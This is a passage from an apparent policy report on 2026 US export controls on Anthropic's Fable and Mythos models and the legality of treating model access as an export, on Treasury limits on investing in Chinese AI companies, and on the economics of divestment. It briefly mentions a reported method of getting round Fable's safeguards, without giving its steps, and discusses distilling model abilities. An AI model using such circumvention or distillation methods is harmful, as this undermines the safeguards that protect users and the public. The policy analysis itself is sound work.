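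The government may also have had reasons it did not make public. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials worried about a group linked to China gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. The report would help explain why the order covered Mythos even though the demonstration concerned Fable's safeguards.

According to CNA, Anthropic was already suing the administration over a supply-chain blacklisting that followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, he encouraged suspicions that the administration was punishing the company. Reddie suggests that Anthropic may also have had a political purpose in shutting down access completely.

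#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, who until then had been unable to work with the model. Fable stayed under the full restriction.

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in return the company had promised to tell officials about malicious use, to find and deal with security risks, and to take part in setting standards for later models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments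 or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic's own post is more specific about what it offered. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to:

- Give government testers earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them.
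- Tell officials quickly about serious ways round the safeguards, and share the fixes for testing.
- Set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for it.
- Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

The last three commitments also apply more generally. Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, so the agreement partly extended that work.

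Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, which blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. But it also wrongly flagged more harmless programming requests. On Anthropic's account, customers lost some useful help so that the company could block a method that gave attackers nothing new. The order had, on the government's account, forced the company to fix a serious weakness within weeks.

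One customer, a Californian company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, said that its developers in Canada had immediately lost a tool its business depended on. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns that any foreign business relying on an American model now has to plan for losing it suddenly. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which might allow it to comply with a similar order without shutting out Americans.

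### Does access count as an export?

The order's legality depended on whether a provision allowed Commerce to impose such a broad control, whether the EAR could cover the models, and whether using a model over the internet counted as an export. A later order would raise the same questions.

#### The provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied partly on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. He also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

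Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the EAR provision to restrict every foreign person. Even a programmer in Toronto needed a licence, under a rule about the intelligence services of other countries. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because spies can open accounts anywhere under false names. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything those services might want, which the provision's list of countries seems meant to prevent.

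#### The model as a controlled item

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. However, the weights of Fable and Mythos never left Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights would have affected the company's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the safeguards, but not ordinary users.

Lutnick instead applied the order to the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to systems like Fable.

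The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software, since so many people had access to Fable. This seems doubtful, because users could not obtain the model and pass it on. But if using Fable counts as receiving it, as Commerce's order implied, Anthropic had already given it to a very large part of the public.

#### What "release" means

When a foreign person is inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release because it reveals nothing. Fable's users could see its answers but not how it worked.

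Commerce's own earlier advice was also an obstacle to controlling access by users abroad. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if the provider sends the customer no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that the industry has relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website after the June order.

The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to how the EAR treat ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software converts it into object code, which a computer can run. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, so handing it over is not a release. By the same reasoning, answering users' questions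 should not count as a release just because they could use the answers to copy the model's abilities.

The comparison is imperfect because reconstructing source code is slow, while distillation may be much more practical. The object-code exclusion also applies only to people inside the United States, so it offers little guidance on customers abroad. On the other hand, a person who receives object code has a working copy of the program, while a Fable user receives no copy of the model. Distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities.

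#### Treating the answers as technology

Rozenshtein raises another possibility, which doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. If Fable gives a user in Moscow instructions needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool, the instructions themselves could be technology under the EAR, and Anthropic would plainly have sent them to a foreign person.

This argument would support a control on certain kinds of answer. It gives much weaker support to a ban on all use of a model, since most of a model's answers concern ordinary programming, writing or research. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, which is the factual point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also mentioned no particular answers or the controlled items they might help to make.

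#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which had not become law by November 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to any item subject to the EAR. Those items could include American models as well as rented chips.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, since Congress would not otherwise need to grant it. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency may already have, and a bill that has passed only one chamber does not change the law. WilmerHale points out that BIS itself supported the bill, which is more awkward for the government because it suggests that the agency also doubted its authority.

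Even if the bill passed and BIS could regulate access to controlled items, it would still have to establish that a particular model was one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this by publishing technical criteria and placing models that meet them in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which abilities required a licence.

Sanctions law might offer another route, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", and Anthropic's models or their answers may qualify. According to the Harvard essay, this route is even weaker than the EAR.

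#### Why no court has decided

Legion filed the only known lawsuit against the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and asked the court to cancel the order. Anthropic was not a party and chose to negotiate. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the restrictions, so the court never ruled on them.

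Lutnick did not concede any of the legal points when he withdrew the order. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and a court would have to start from the beginning. The court might never rule, since an 18-day order can seriously damage a business and still end before a judge decides the case. Developers also have reason to settle, because they need the government's goodwill for their next release.

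### What replaced the order

Since July 2026, the United States has relied mainly on cooperation before a model's release and on companies' own rules about whom they serve afterwards.

Before the export-control order on Anthropic's Fable, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 had invited developers to show the government certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. It expressly created no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is when the government has shown that it may use export controls against a model it dislikes. Taking part does not guarantee that a developer will avoid those controls either. Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch and still received the export-control order three days after launch.

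OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, limiting it at first to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part and called the arrangement a short-term step while they worked out a repeatable process. This let the government influence who received the model first without establishing that access was an export. Outsiders had little to examine because there was no published rule or licence decision.

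For ordinary customers, the companies decide. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, compared the rules of three American developers in the summer of 2026:

| Developer | Access for Chinese customers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limits access in China and Hong Kong |
| OpenAI | Restricts access in China and Hong Kong; serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, where it can enforce its protections |
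| Google | Permits services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that ban distillation |

These differences matter most for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales appear to have been lawful, even though all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list. OpenAI later suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation.

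BIS applies a headquarters test to chip purchases, but no equivalent exists for accounts with American AI developers, so it would have treated the same subsidiaries very differently had they been buying chips. Any Chinese group with an office in Singapore can easily get round a rule based on location. Basing the rule on ownership makes it harder to evade, but developers then have to find out who owns their customers and, if those customers resell access, who owns the buyers.

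The Atlantic Council recommends making resellers and business customers disclose their owners. The recommendation draws on its research into spyware companies, which often set up subsidiaries in countries with looser rules. The Israeli company QuaDream, for instance, used one outside Israel to reach European buyers. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the spyware companies were sellers trying to escape controls. AI models are sold by a few large American companies that the government can easily find, and the difficulty is identifying the buyers.

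Adding a buyer to the Entity List would not necessarily stop it from using American models. If BIS's old opinions are right that using software remotely is not an export, an American developer could lawfully sell a listed company access to its models. The Anthropic case did not settle whether remote use is an export, so the listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex may not prevent it from using an American model.

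The November 2026 rule on data centres may indirectly restrict some access to AI models, because it also covers customers that provide models to Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight explain. Read literally, the rule could cover an American developer that rents a data centre in Singapore and uses it to serve a model to Alibaba's subsidiary. The rule would apply only above 12 million TPP, and the developer could avoid it by running the model in the United States.

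## Government bans on investing in Chinese AI companies

Export controls limit what Chinese developers can get from American suppliers, and two US Treasury programmes limit what they can raise from American investors. The first bars Americans from trading the public securities of companies on the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, or NS-CMIC List. ("SDN" refers to the Treasury's main sanctions list, which is much stricter.) The second, the outbound investment rules, mainly covers private investment, such as a venture capital fund buying shares in a start-up.

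| | NS-CMIC List | Outbound investment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Orders 13959 (2020) and 14032 (2021) | Executive Order 14105 (2023) and the COINS Act (2025) |
| Companies covered | Those the Treasury names | Any with certain ties to China that work on certain technologies |
| Investments covered | Publicly traded shares and bonds, and funds that hold them | Private stakes, convertible debt, joint ventures, new operations in China |
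| Main gap | Companies that have not gone public | Most publicly traded securities |

Together, these bans still allow Americans to buy public shares in a Chinese AI company that isn't on the NS-CMIC List, even if buying a private stake in the same company would have been illegal the year before.

### The ban on public securities

President Trump created the securities ban in November 2020 for companies that the Defense Department had linked to the Chinese military. Two months later, the New York Stock Exchange delisted China's three big state telecoms companies. The department's evidence was sometimes thin. It had designated the phone maker Xiaomi partly because of the company's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. A federal judge suspended the designation in March 2021 after Xiaomi sued.

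In June 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14032 put the Treasury in charge of deciding which companies to list and changed the criteria. The Treasury can list a company that works or has worked in China's defence or surveillance-technology sector, or that owns or belongs to such a company. The first list had 59 companies, including Huawei, Hikvision and SMIC.

The ban on purchases begins 60 days after a company is listed, and investors have a year from the listing to sell what they hold. They may keep the securities after that, but they need the Treasury's permission to sell them. The ban does not stop Americans from supplying the company or buying its products.

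### SenseTime's flotation

SenseTime, the face-recognition company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, was about to go public in Hong Kong in December 2021. It planned to raise up to $767 million by selling 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each. On 10 December, the day SenseTime was due to set the price, the Treasury put the company on the NS-CMIC List, alleging that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software to identify Uighurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded.

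The company postponed the sale on 13 December and relaunched it a week later, with the same number of shares and the same price range. This time it excluded American investors. The shares began trading on 30 December at HK$3.85, so the company raised:

1.5 billion × HK$3.85 ≈ HK$5.8 billion, or about $740 million

That was less than 4 per cent below the most it could have raised under the original plan.

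Chinese state money replaced much of the investment that the ban blocked. In Hong Kong share offerings, "cornerstone" investors agree in advance to buy a fixed amount and hold it for some months. SenseTime's cornerstone investors had promised about $450 million before the ban and bought about $510 million of shares after it, roughly two-thirds of the sale. The largest was the state-backed Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, and investment companies owned by local government in Shanghai also took part.

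The order's ban on buying SenseTime's securities took effect only on 8 February 2022, after the company's flotation in December. Americans could probably have bought the shares lawfully at the flotation, but they would have had less than a year to sell them. SenseTime excluded American investors anyway, citing the changing American rules, so the order's effect went beyond what it prohibited.

The case is good evidence that a ban on American investment could not stop a stock market listing. It is weaker evidence about the cost of replacing that money, because state investors may have bought shares to support the company. The shares lost almost half their value on 30 June 2022, the day the cornerstone investors became free to sell. The initial share price had depended on most of the shares being locked up, but the fall doesn't show what American buyers would have paid.

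### The outbound rules

President Biden ordered the second programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025, according to the US Treasury Department. They apply to investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The Treasury concentrates on private deals because these bring more than money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), it chose investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". A venture investor may sit on a start-up's board, help it recruit and introduce it to customers, while someone who buys a few hundred shares on an exchange does none of this. The exception for public securities fits this reasoning, and investors lose it if their shares come with more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder.

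The rules bind American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also report its foreign subsidiaries' notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. An American partner at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct the fund into a deal that would be illegal for an American. The rules apply to investments in Chinese companies and in companies that are at least half Chinese-owned. They can also apply to investments in a foreign company with a stake in a Chinese one, if the Chinese company accounts for most of the foreign company's revenue, profit or spending.

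The Treasury does not publish a list of covered companies, according to Mondaq's *Treasury's New Outbound Investment Security Program Rule*. It also does not approve deals in advance. Investors therefore have to make inquiries and decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, needs a notice within 30 days of closing, or is outside the rules.

#### Where the lines fall for AI

The answer depends on what the target's AI system is for and how much computing went into training it:

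| Result | Purpose of the system | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Only or intentionally for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences |
| Notice | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots; also systems designed for military or surveillance use among other uses | More than 10²³ |
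| Neither | Anything else | 10²³ or fewer |

Meeting either test is enough. Running at 40 per cent of their advertised speed, about 3,250 H100s could reach the ban threshold in 90 days, and 33 could reach the notice threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would be over the ban threshold. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴, falls in the notice tier. If DeepSeek had been selling private shares when V3 was its largest model, an American fund could have bought some and filed a notice afterwards, as long as DeepSeek didn't intend the model for military or surveillance use.

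A notifiable deal becomes a prohibited one if the target is on certain government lists, including the Entity List and the NS-CMIC List. The agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department held back the listing, so notifiable investments in DeepSeek did not become prohibited.

#### Exceptions and penalties

Besides public securities, the rules exempt some stakes in investment funds. An American may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund that invests in covered companies, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for a banned deal. The rules also exempt some transfers within a corporate group and shares that employees receive as pay. Investors may still meet binding commitments made before 2 January 2025, so American money can keep going into older Chinese funds for years.

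Anyone who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also cancel a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell.

### How the Treasury has used the rules

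Mondaq's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started* reports that the Treasury put David Shogren in charge of the new office. He had run monitoring and enforcement for the Treasury's programme on foreign investment in the United States. In the first week of May 2025, the Treasury sent several American investors questions about possible violations, according to Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025).

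One inquiry reportedly concerned Benchmark, a Californian venture firm that had led a $75 million investment in the Chinese-founded company behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research by itself. Manus ran on models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude. A company like this may not have trained a model above any threshold, so it is doubtful that the current AI tests cover it.

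By October 2026, the Treasury had received about 100 notices of investments in semiconductors and AI from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). That is about five a month, but the number alone is weak evidence of how many deals the rules stopped, since an investor who abandons a deal has nothing to report.

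The Treasury announced its first penalty on 7 October 2026. A Chinese fund owned by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics and AI company. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 for not reporting the deal, which is more than twice the investment and just over half the maximum penalty.

Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests that the deal had to be reported to the Treasury because Noematrix intended its AI to control robots. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) points out that nothing in the Treasury's announcement indicated that the investment itself was prohibited. The Treasury identified this small deal through its own monitoring, which shows that it looks for such deals and can find them. The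 fine doesn't show that the programme has kept money from an advanced developer.

### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

The programme was based only on a presidential order until 18 December 2025, when Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The act put the system of bans and notices into law for seven years. It added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the fields covered, and expanded the list of countries to include Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also lets the President impose sanctions on certain companies tied to China. The Treasury must issue new regulations by 13 March 2027.

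The Treasury published its proposal in October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The current rules stay in force in the meantime. The proposal would remove the three tiers for AI and bar Americans from making a covered investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's purpose or training compute.

The term "AI system" would include robots, autonomous vehicles and any application that runs on a model. A company would count as a developer if it "enhances or extends" somebody else's model, for instance by building an agent on it, so the new definition would clearly fit a company like the one behind Manus. A holding company that only oversees a subsidiary's AI work could also count. The only explicit exemption is for using an off-the-shelf system internally and non-commercially. Holland & Knight concludes that the ban would likely cover most China-based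 companies with an AI-enabled product.

The proposal would hardly change how the outbound rules treat public securities. The $50,000 exception covers only notifiable deals, and no AI deal would be notifiable under the proposal. ETV Bharat's *US Treasury Proposes A Rule To Crack Down On High-Tech Investments* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, is therefore wrong about AI when it says that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Amidi's investment would probably be illegal.

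#### The Treasury's reason

The Treasury argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* explains that developers now improve their models with synthetic data generated by other models and with new methods of training after the main run. The Treasury also says that end uses have become harder to isolate.

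DeepSeek's V3 falls in the tier that only requires investors to notify the government, which suggests that the criticism of compute thresholds is sound. Investors also struggle to apply the thresholds, because a private company might not disclose its training runs and can change its customers after the deal. Under a flat ban, investors would not have to answer most of these questions.

Even if no single measure identifies the advanced models, the Treasury need not ban investment in every AI system. It could combine several measures, or ban investment in named companies and require notice of investments in others. National Law Review (2026) points out that the COINS Act allows the Treasury to set technical limits for both the ban and the notice requirement, and did not compel it to abandon them. The Treasury has asked for alternatives that would serve the same goal.

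#### Objections to the proposal

The breadth of the ban is an obvious thing for the comments to criticize. Investors might be barred from a Chinese company that adds a language model to its accounting software, just as they would be from one that trains frontier models. It is still unresolved whether simply building a third-party model into a commercial product counts as development.

Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) identifies other ambiguities in the proposal. The proposal covers work that a company does "in collaboration with" an affiliate, but doesn't explain what this means. The Treasury also says that buying into a fund that already holds Chinese companies may count as an indirect investment in them, but doesn't say when it would. An American university endowment joining a large international fund might therefore have to examine everything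 the fund already owns.

Under the proposal, a party to a planned deal could ask the Treasury whether the deal is prohibited, but only after putting the main terms in a binding document. The Treasury could decline to answer, and any answer it gave would not be binding. National Law Review reports that the Treasury does not plan to publish a list of covered companies for now, although the COINS Act would let it create one.

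Some American business groups supported the narrower programme but worried that foreign firms would take the market share Americans gave up, according to the Congressional Research Service. A wider ban would increase that risk.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defends the proposal by arguing that capital can speed up the development of military technology as surely as sharing know-how can. His argument is strongest for companies that have trouble raising money elsewhere.

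Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that is generally relaxed about technology controls. Chinese developers are much shorter of chips than of money, yet the administration approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers while proposing to ban a $90,000 stake in a robotics start-up.

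### American venture money before and after 2023

American investors were important to Chinese AI before the restrictions. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University counted 401 deals with American participants from 2015 to 2021, or 17 per cent of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. These deals raised $40.2 billion, including money from Chinese and other non-American investors.

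Most of the decline in American venture investment in China came before the ban. According to PitchBook, American venture investment in Chinese companies of all kinds fell by 70 per cent, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. President Biden signed his order in 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025. Beijing's campaign against its internet companies, its Covid lockdowns and the poor prospects for Chinese listings in New York had already made China less attractive, while interest rates were rising in the United States.

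Some investors may have left because they expected a ban. Congress had been discussing limits on outbound investment for years, so the timing alone doesn't rule this out. A better test would compare investment in Chinese AI with investment in Chinese industries that went through the same slump but weren't covered by the rules. Even that comparison would be flawed, because AI investment boomed worldwide after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If American investment in Chinese AI had held steady, the ban could still have prevented a large increase.

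The notices suggest that Americans kept investing. Weinstein and Luong's 401 deals also average about five a month. The two counts can't be compared closely, because the notices include semiconductors, leave out some AI deals, and may count one deal several times if several Americans took part.

#### The split of Sequoia

Sequoia Capital, one of the largest American venture firms, announced in June 2023 that its Chinese business would become a separate firm, now called HongShan or HSG. Sequoia cited confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between companies that its different branches had backed. Political pressure was also growing, and the announcement came two months before President Biden's order. GGV Capital, another firm with large Chinese holdings, announced a similar split that September.

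The split ended Sequoia's part in running the Chinese business, the kind of involvement the Treasury wanted to stop, but it had much less effect on the business's access to money. The Chinese branch had raised about $9 billion in 2022, and it kept its local partners and their knowledge of the market. HongShan went on to back Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The split happened before any ban existed, though political pressure may have helped cause it. The intangible benefits that Sequoia had already passed on stayed in China.

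### Who can replace American investors

Like SenseTime, China Telecom and China Mobile found other sources of money. After losing their New York listings, each raised more than $7 billion by selling shares in Shanghai. But both were established state companies, which investors find much easier to value than an AI start-up with no profits.

Chinese AI start-ups have found backers too. Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu in 2024. In January 2026 Zhipu and its rival MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, each raising more than $500 million. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was one of MiniMax's cornerstone investors. In early 2025 the Chinese government also set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion.

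Several of the biggest Chinese developers hardly need outside investors. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek, and Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and the outbound rules exempt ordinary purchases of them. Alibaba's inclusion on the Pentagon's 1260H list does not prohibit such purchases either, although some American pension funds choose to sell their holdings in companies on the list.

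A ban on American capital therefore mostly affects young private companies that cannot yet finance themselves or go public. It can make capital more expensive for them or leave them with less experienced investors. State funds often expect a company to open an office or factory in their region, which may not suit its business. These disadvantages could slow some start-ups, but a company with good prospects can raise money elsewhere.

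The US government can reduce the number of other investors available to Chinese AI companies if it has leverage over those investors. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, after American officials pressed it over its ties to China. G42 wanted American chips and partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it two months later. This pressure cannot work on Chinese state funds, because they need nothing comparable from the US government.

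## Voluntary divestment and shareholder pressure

Investors can pressure AI companies even where no law requires it. They can sell their shares, refuse to provide new money, or keep their shares and press managers to change. The best-documented cases involve makers of surveillance technology, and few involve developers of frontier models.

### What a sale changes

When an investor sells shares on an exchange, another investor buys them, and the company neither gains nor loses money. The company gets money from investors only when it issues new shares or bonds, in what economists call the primary market.

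A sale between investors can still hurt the company by raising its cost of capital, the return investors expect for funding it. If many investors refuse to hold the company's shares, the price falls until others are willing to hold more of them. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and some projects are no longer worth funding.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled divestment from polluting companies. When some investors exclude a stock, those who remain carry more of its risk and want a higher return for doing so.

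**Illustration.** Suppose that investors with a tenth of all wealth exclude a stock. The others must now hold all of it, so each holds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1.11 times as much as before. In a simple model, the return they require for the stock's specific risk (the risk from the company's own fortunes, as opposed to the whole market's) rises in the same proportion, by about 11 per cent. If it was 0.5 percentage points, it becomes:

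0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56 percentage points

For a company raising $1 billion, the difference is worth about $560,000 a year.

A company will reform only if divestment raises its cost of capital by more than the cost of reforming. Using realistic numbers, Heinkel and colleagues found that no polluter would reform unless investors controlling more than 20 per cent of funds excluded polluters. At the time, such investors controlled at most 10 per cent.

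#### Why the effect may be even smaller

The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derive a formula for how much divestment raises the cost of capital of a whole group of excluded companies, compared with the rest of the market:

increase ≈ market risk premium × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return that stocks pay over safe assets. V is the excluded companies' fraction of the market's value, γ is the fraction of wealth held by investors who exclude them, and ρ is the correlation between the returns of excluded and permitted stocks. The formula assumes the excluded stocks are about as volatile as the market.

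If a tenth of investors take part, the term γ/(1 − γ) is 11 per cent, as in the illustration. The last term makes the result much smaller. If excluded and permitted shares mostly rise and fall together, investors can swap one for the other without much extra risk, so they need only a small discount.

Berk and van Binsbergen apply the formula to American shares, using the companies left out of FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain social standards. These made up 27 per cent of the market, and their correlation with the others was 0.93. About 2 per cent of the money in mutual funds was in funds that invest on social or environmental grounds. The result is:

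6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

On $1 billion, this is about $44,000 a year. If a tenth of investors took part, the formula would give about $240,000. In a later summary, *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) conclude that socially responsible investors would need to hold over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

They also studied how share prices changed when companies joined or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose by about 0.24 per cent when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

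These figures don't apply directly to Chinese AI companies. A few surveillance companies make up much less than 27 per cent of any large market, which would make the effect smaller. But their shares may be more volatile and harder to replace with similar ones, which would make it larger.

Refusing to fund a start-up may do more than selling shares in a large listed company, because private companies raise money from a limited number of investors and have no exchange where others can buy in. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a review of earlier research which found that divestment had little or no lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares but could affect the cost of capital for other assets. Berk and van Binsbergen are sceptical even of withholding money from start-ups, because they think other investors will usually fund a profitable project. SenseTime's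 flotation supports their view, since Chinese state funds replaced the excluded American investors.

### Selling or voting

Shareholders who keep their shares can vote. Broccardo and colleagues compare the two strategies in a model where a company does harm worth *h* to the world and can stop by spending *d*. Investors give a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the welfare of other people. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes to stop the harm if:

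λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

The left side is the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' losses, weighted by how much the shareholder cares. The right side is the shareholder's own loss. For someone with a small stake in each of many companies, *s* is close to zero, and so is their own loss. Anyone with a λ above zero then votes to stop whenever *h* is greater than *d*, so a majority of shareholders who care only slightly is enough to win the vote.

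In 1984, the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million on burning a toxic substance that it was releasing into the Ohio River, where the pollution did an estimated $350 million of harm. Incineration would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 (at today's market size) about 19 cents. It would have cost an owner with a 20 per cent stake $3.8 million, so a large shareholder has much more reason to vote for pollution.

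Selling works less well in the model. If a fraction μ of investors will hold only clean companies, the market value of each company falls by μ × *d*, because other investors buy the cheaper shares and support the price. Out of *N* companies, the number that reform is:

μN − μ(1 − μ)d/k

Here *k* measures the discount investors need before they will hold more shares. If *d/k* is half of *N* and a tenth of investors divest, only 5.5 per cent of companies reform. If investors need almost no discount, *k* is close to zero and no companies reform.

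Investors who divest also give up some return, and each has to decide whether the result is worth that loss. In the model, nobody divests if even the most concerned investor values the harm avoided at less than three-quarters of the cost of stopping it.

However, the ranking changes if most shareholders don't care about the harm at all. They would vote down any costly reform, while divestment might still make some companies change. The better strategy therefore depends on who controls the company. At Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, five state-owned corporations together hold more than 40 per cent of the shares, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*. The state is also an important customer for surveillance, so outside shareholders had little chance of winning a vote against it.

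The model also makes voting look easier than it is. It assumes that the vote binds the company and that everyone knows how large the harm is. In practice, somebody has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot, and shareholders may disagree about whether the company is doing any harm.

### American institutions behind SenseTime and Megvii

In *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China’s Surveillance State*, written for BuzzFeed News, Mac (2019) found that six universities and at least 19 public pension plans in the US had an indirect interest in one or both of the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. They had invested in private funds as limited partners, supplying capital while the funds' managers chose the investments.

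Princeton, Duke and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology backed Qiming Venture Partners, which joined a $100 million investment in Megvii in 2016. The University of Texas System, Northwestern University and Oregon's state treasury backed GGV Capital, which joined a $750 million investment in Megvii in 2019. Fourteen public pension plans had stakes in SenseTime through the private equity firm Silver Lake, including plans for Texas teachers and California public employees. The University of Michigan and the Rockefeller Foundation backed an early investor in SenseTime.

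The sums are totals for each funding round and include money from Chinese and other foreign investors. Few of the institutions disclosed how much of their own money had reached SenseTime or Megvii. But these were primary investments, so the funds, unlike buyers on an exchange, were giving the companies money they could spend.

Limited partners had little ability to divest from a single company. They could negotiate exclusions before committing money, and some had excluded industries such as firearms and gambling. One Silicon Valley investor told Mac he had never seen such a clause about human rights. A Princeton spokesperson said the university had no control over an outside manager's individual investments.

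The response was small. The Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association said it would evaluate its exposure and was in contact with Silver Lake. When BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech* appeared the following month, the association was still the only limited partner to have promised a review. Qiming's founding managing partner told Mac that the firm had sold nearly all of its stake in Megvii over the previous year, but he did not answer questions about Xinjiang.

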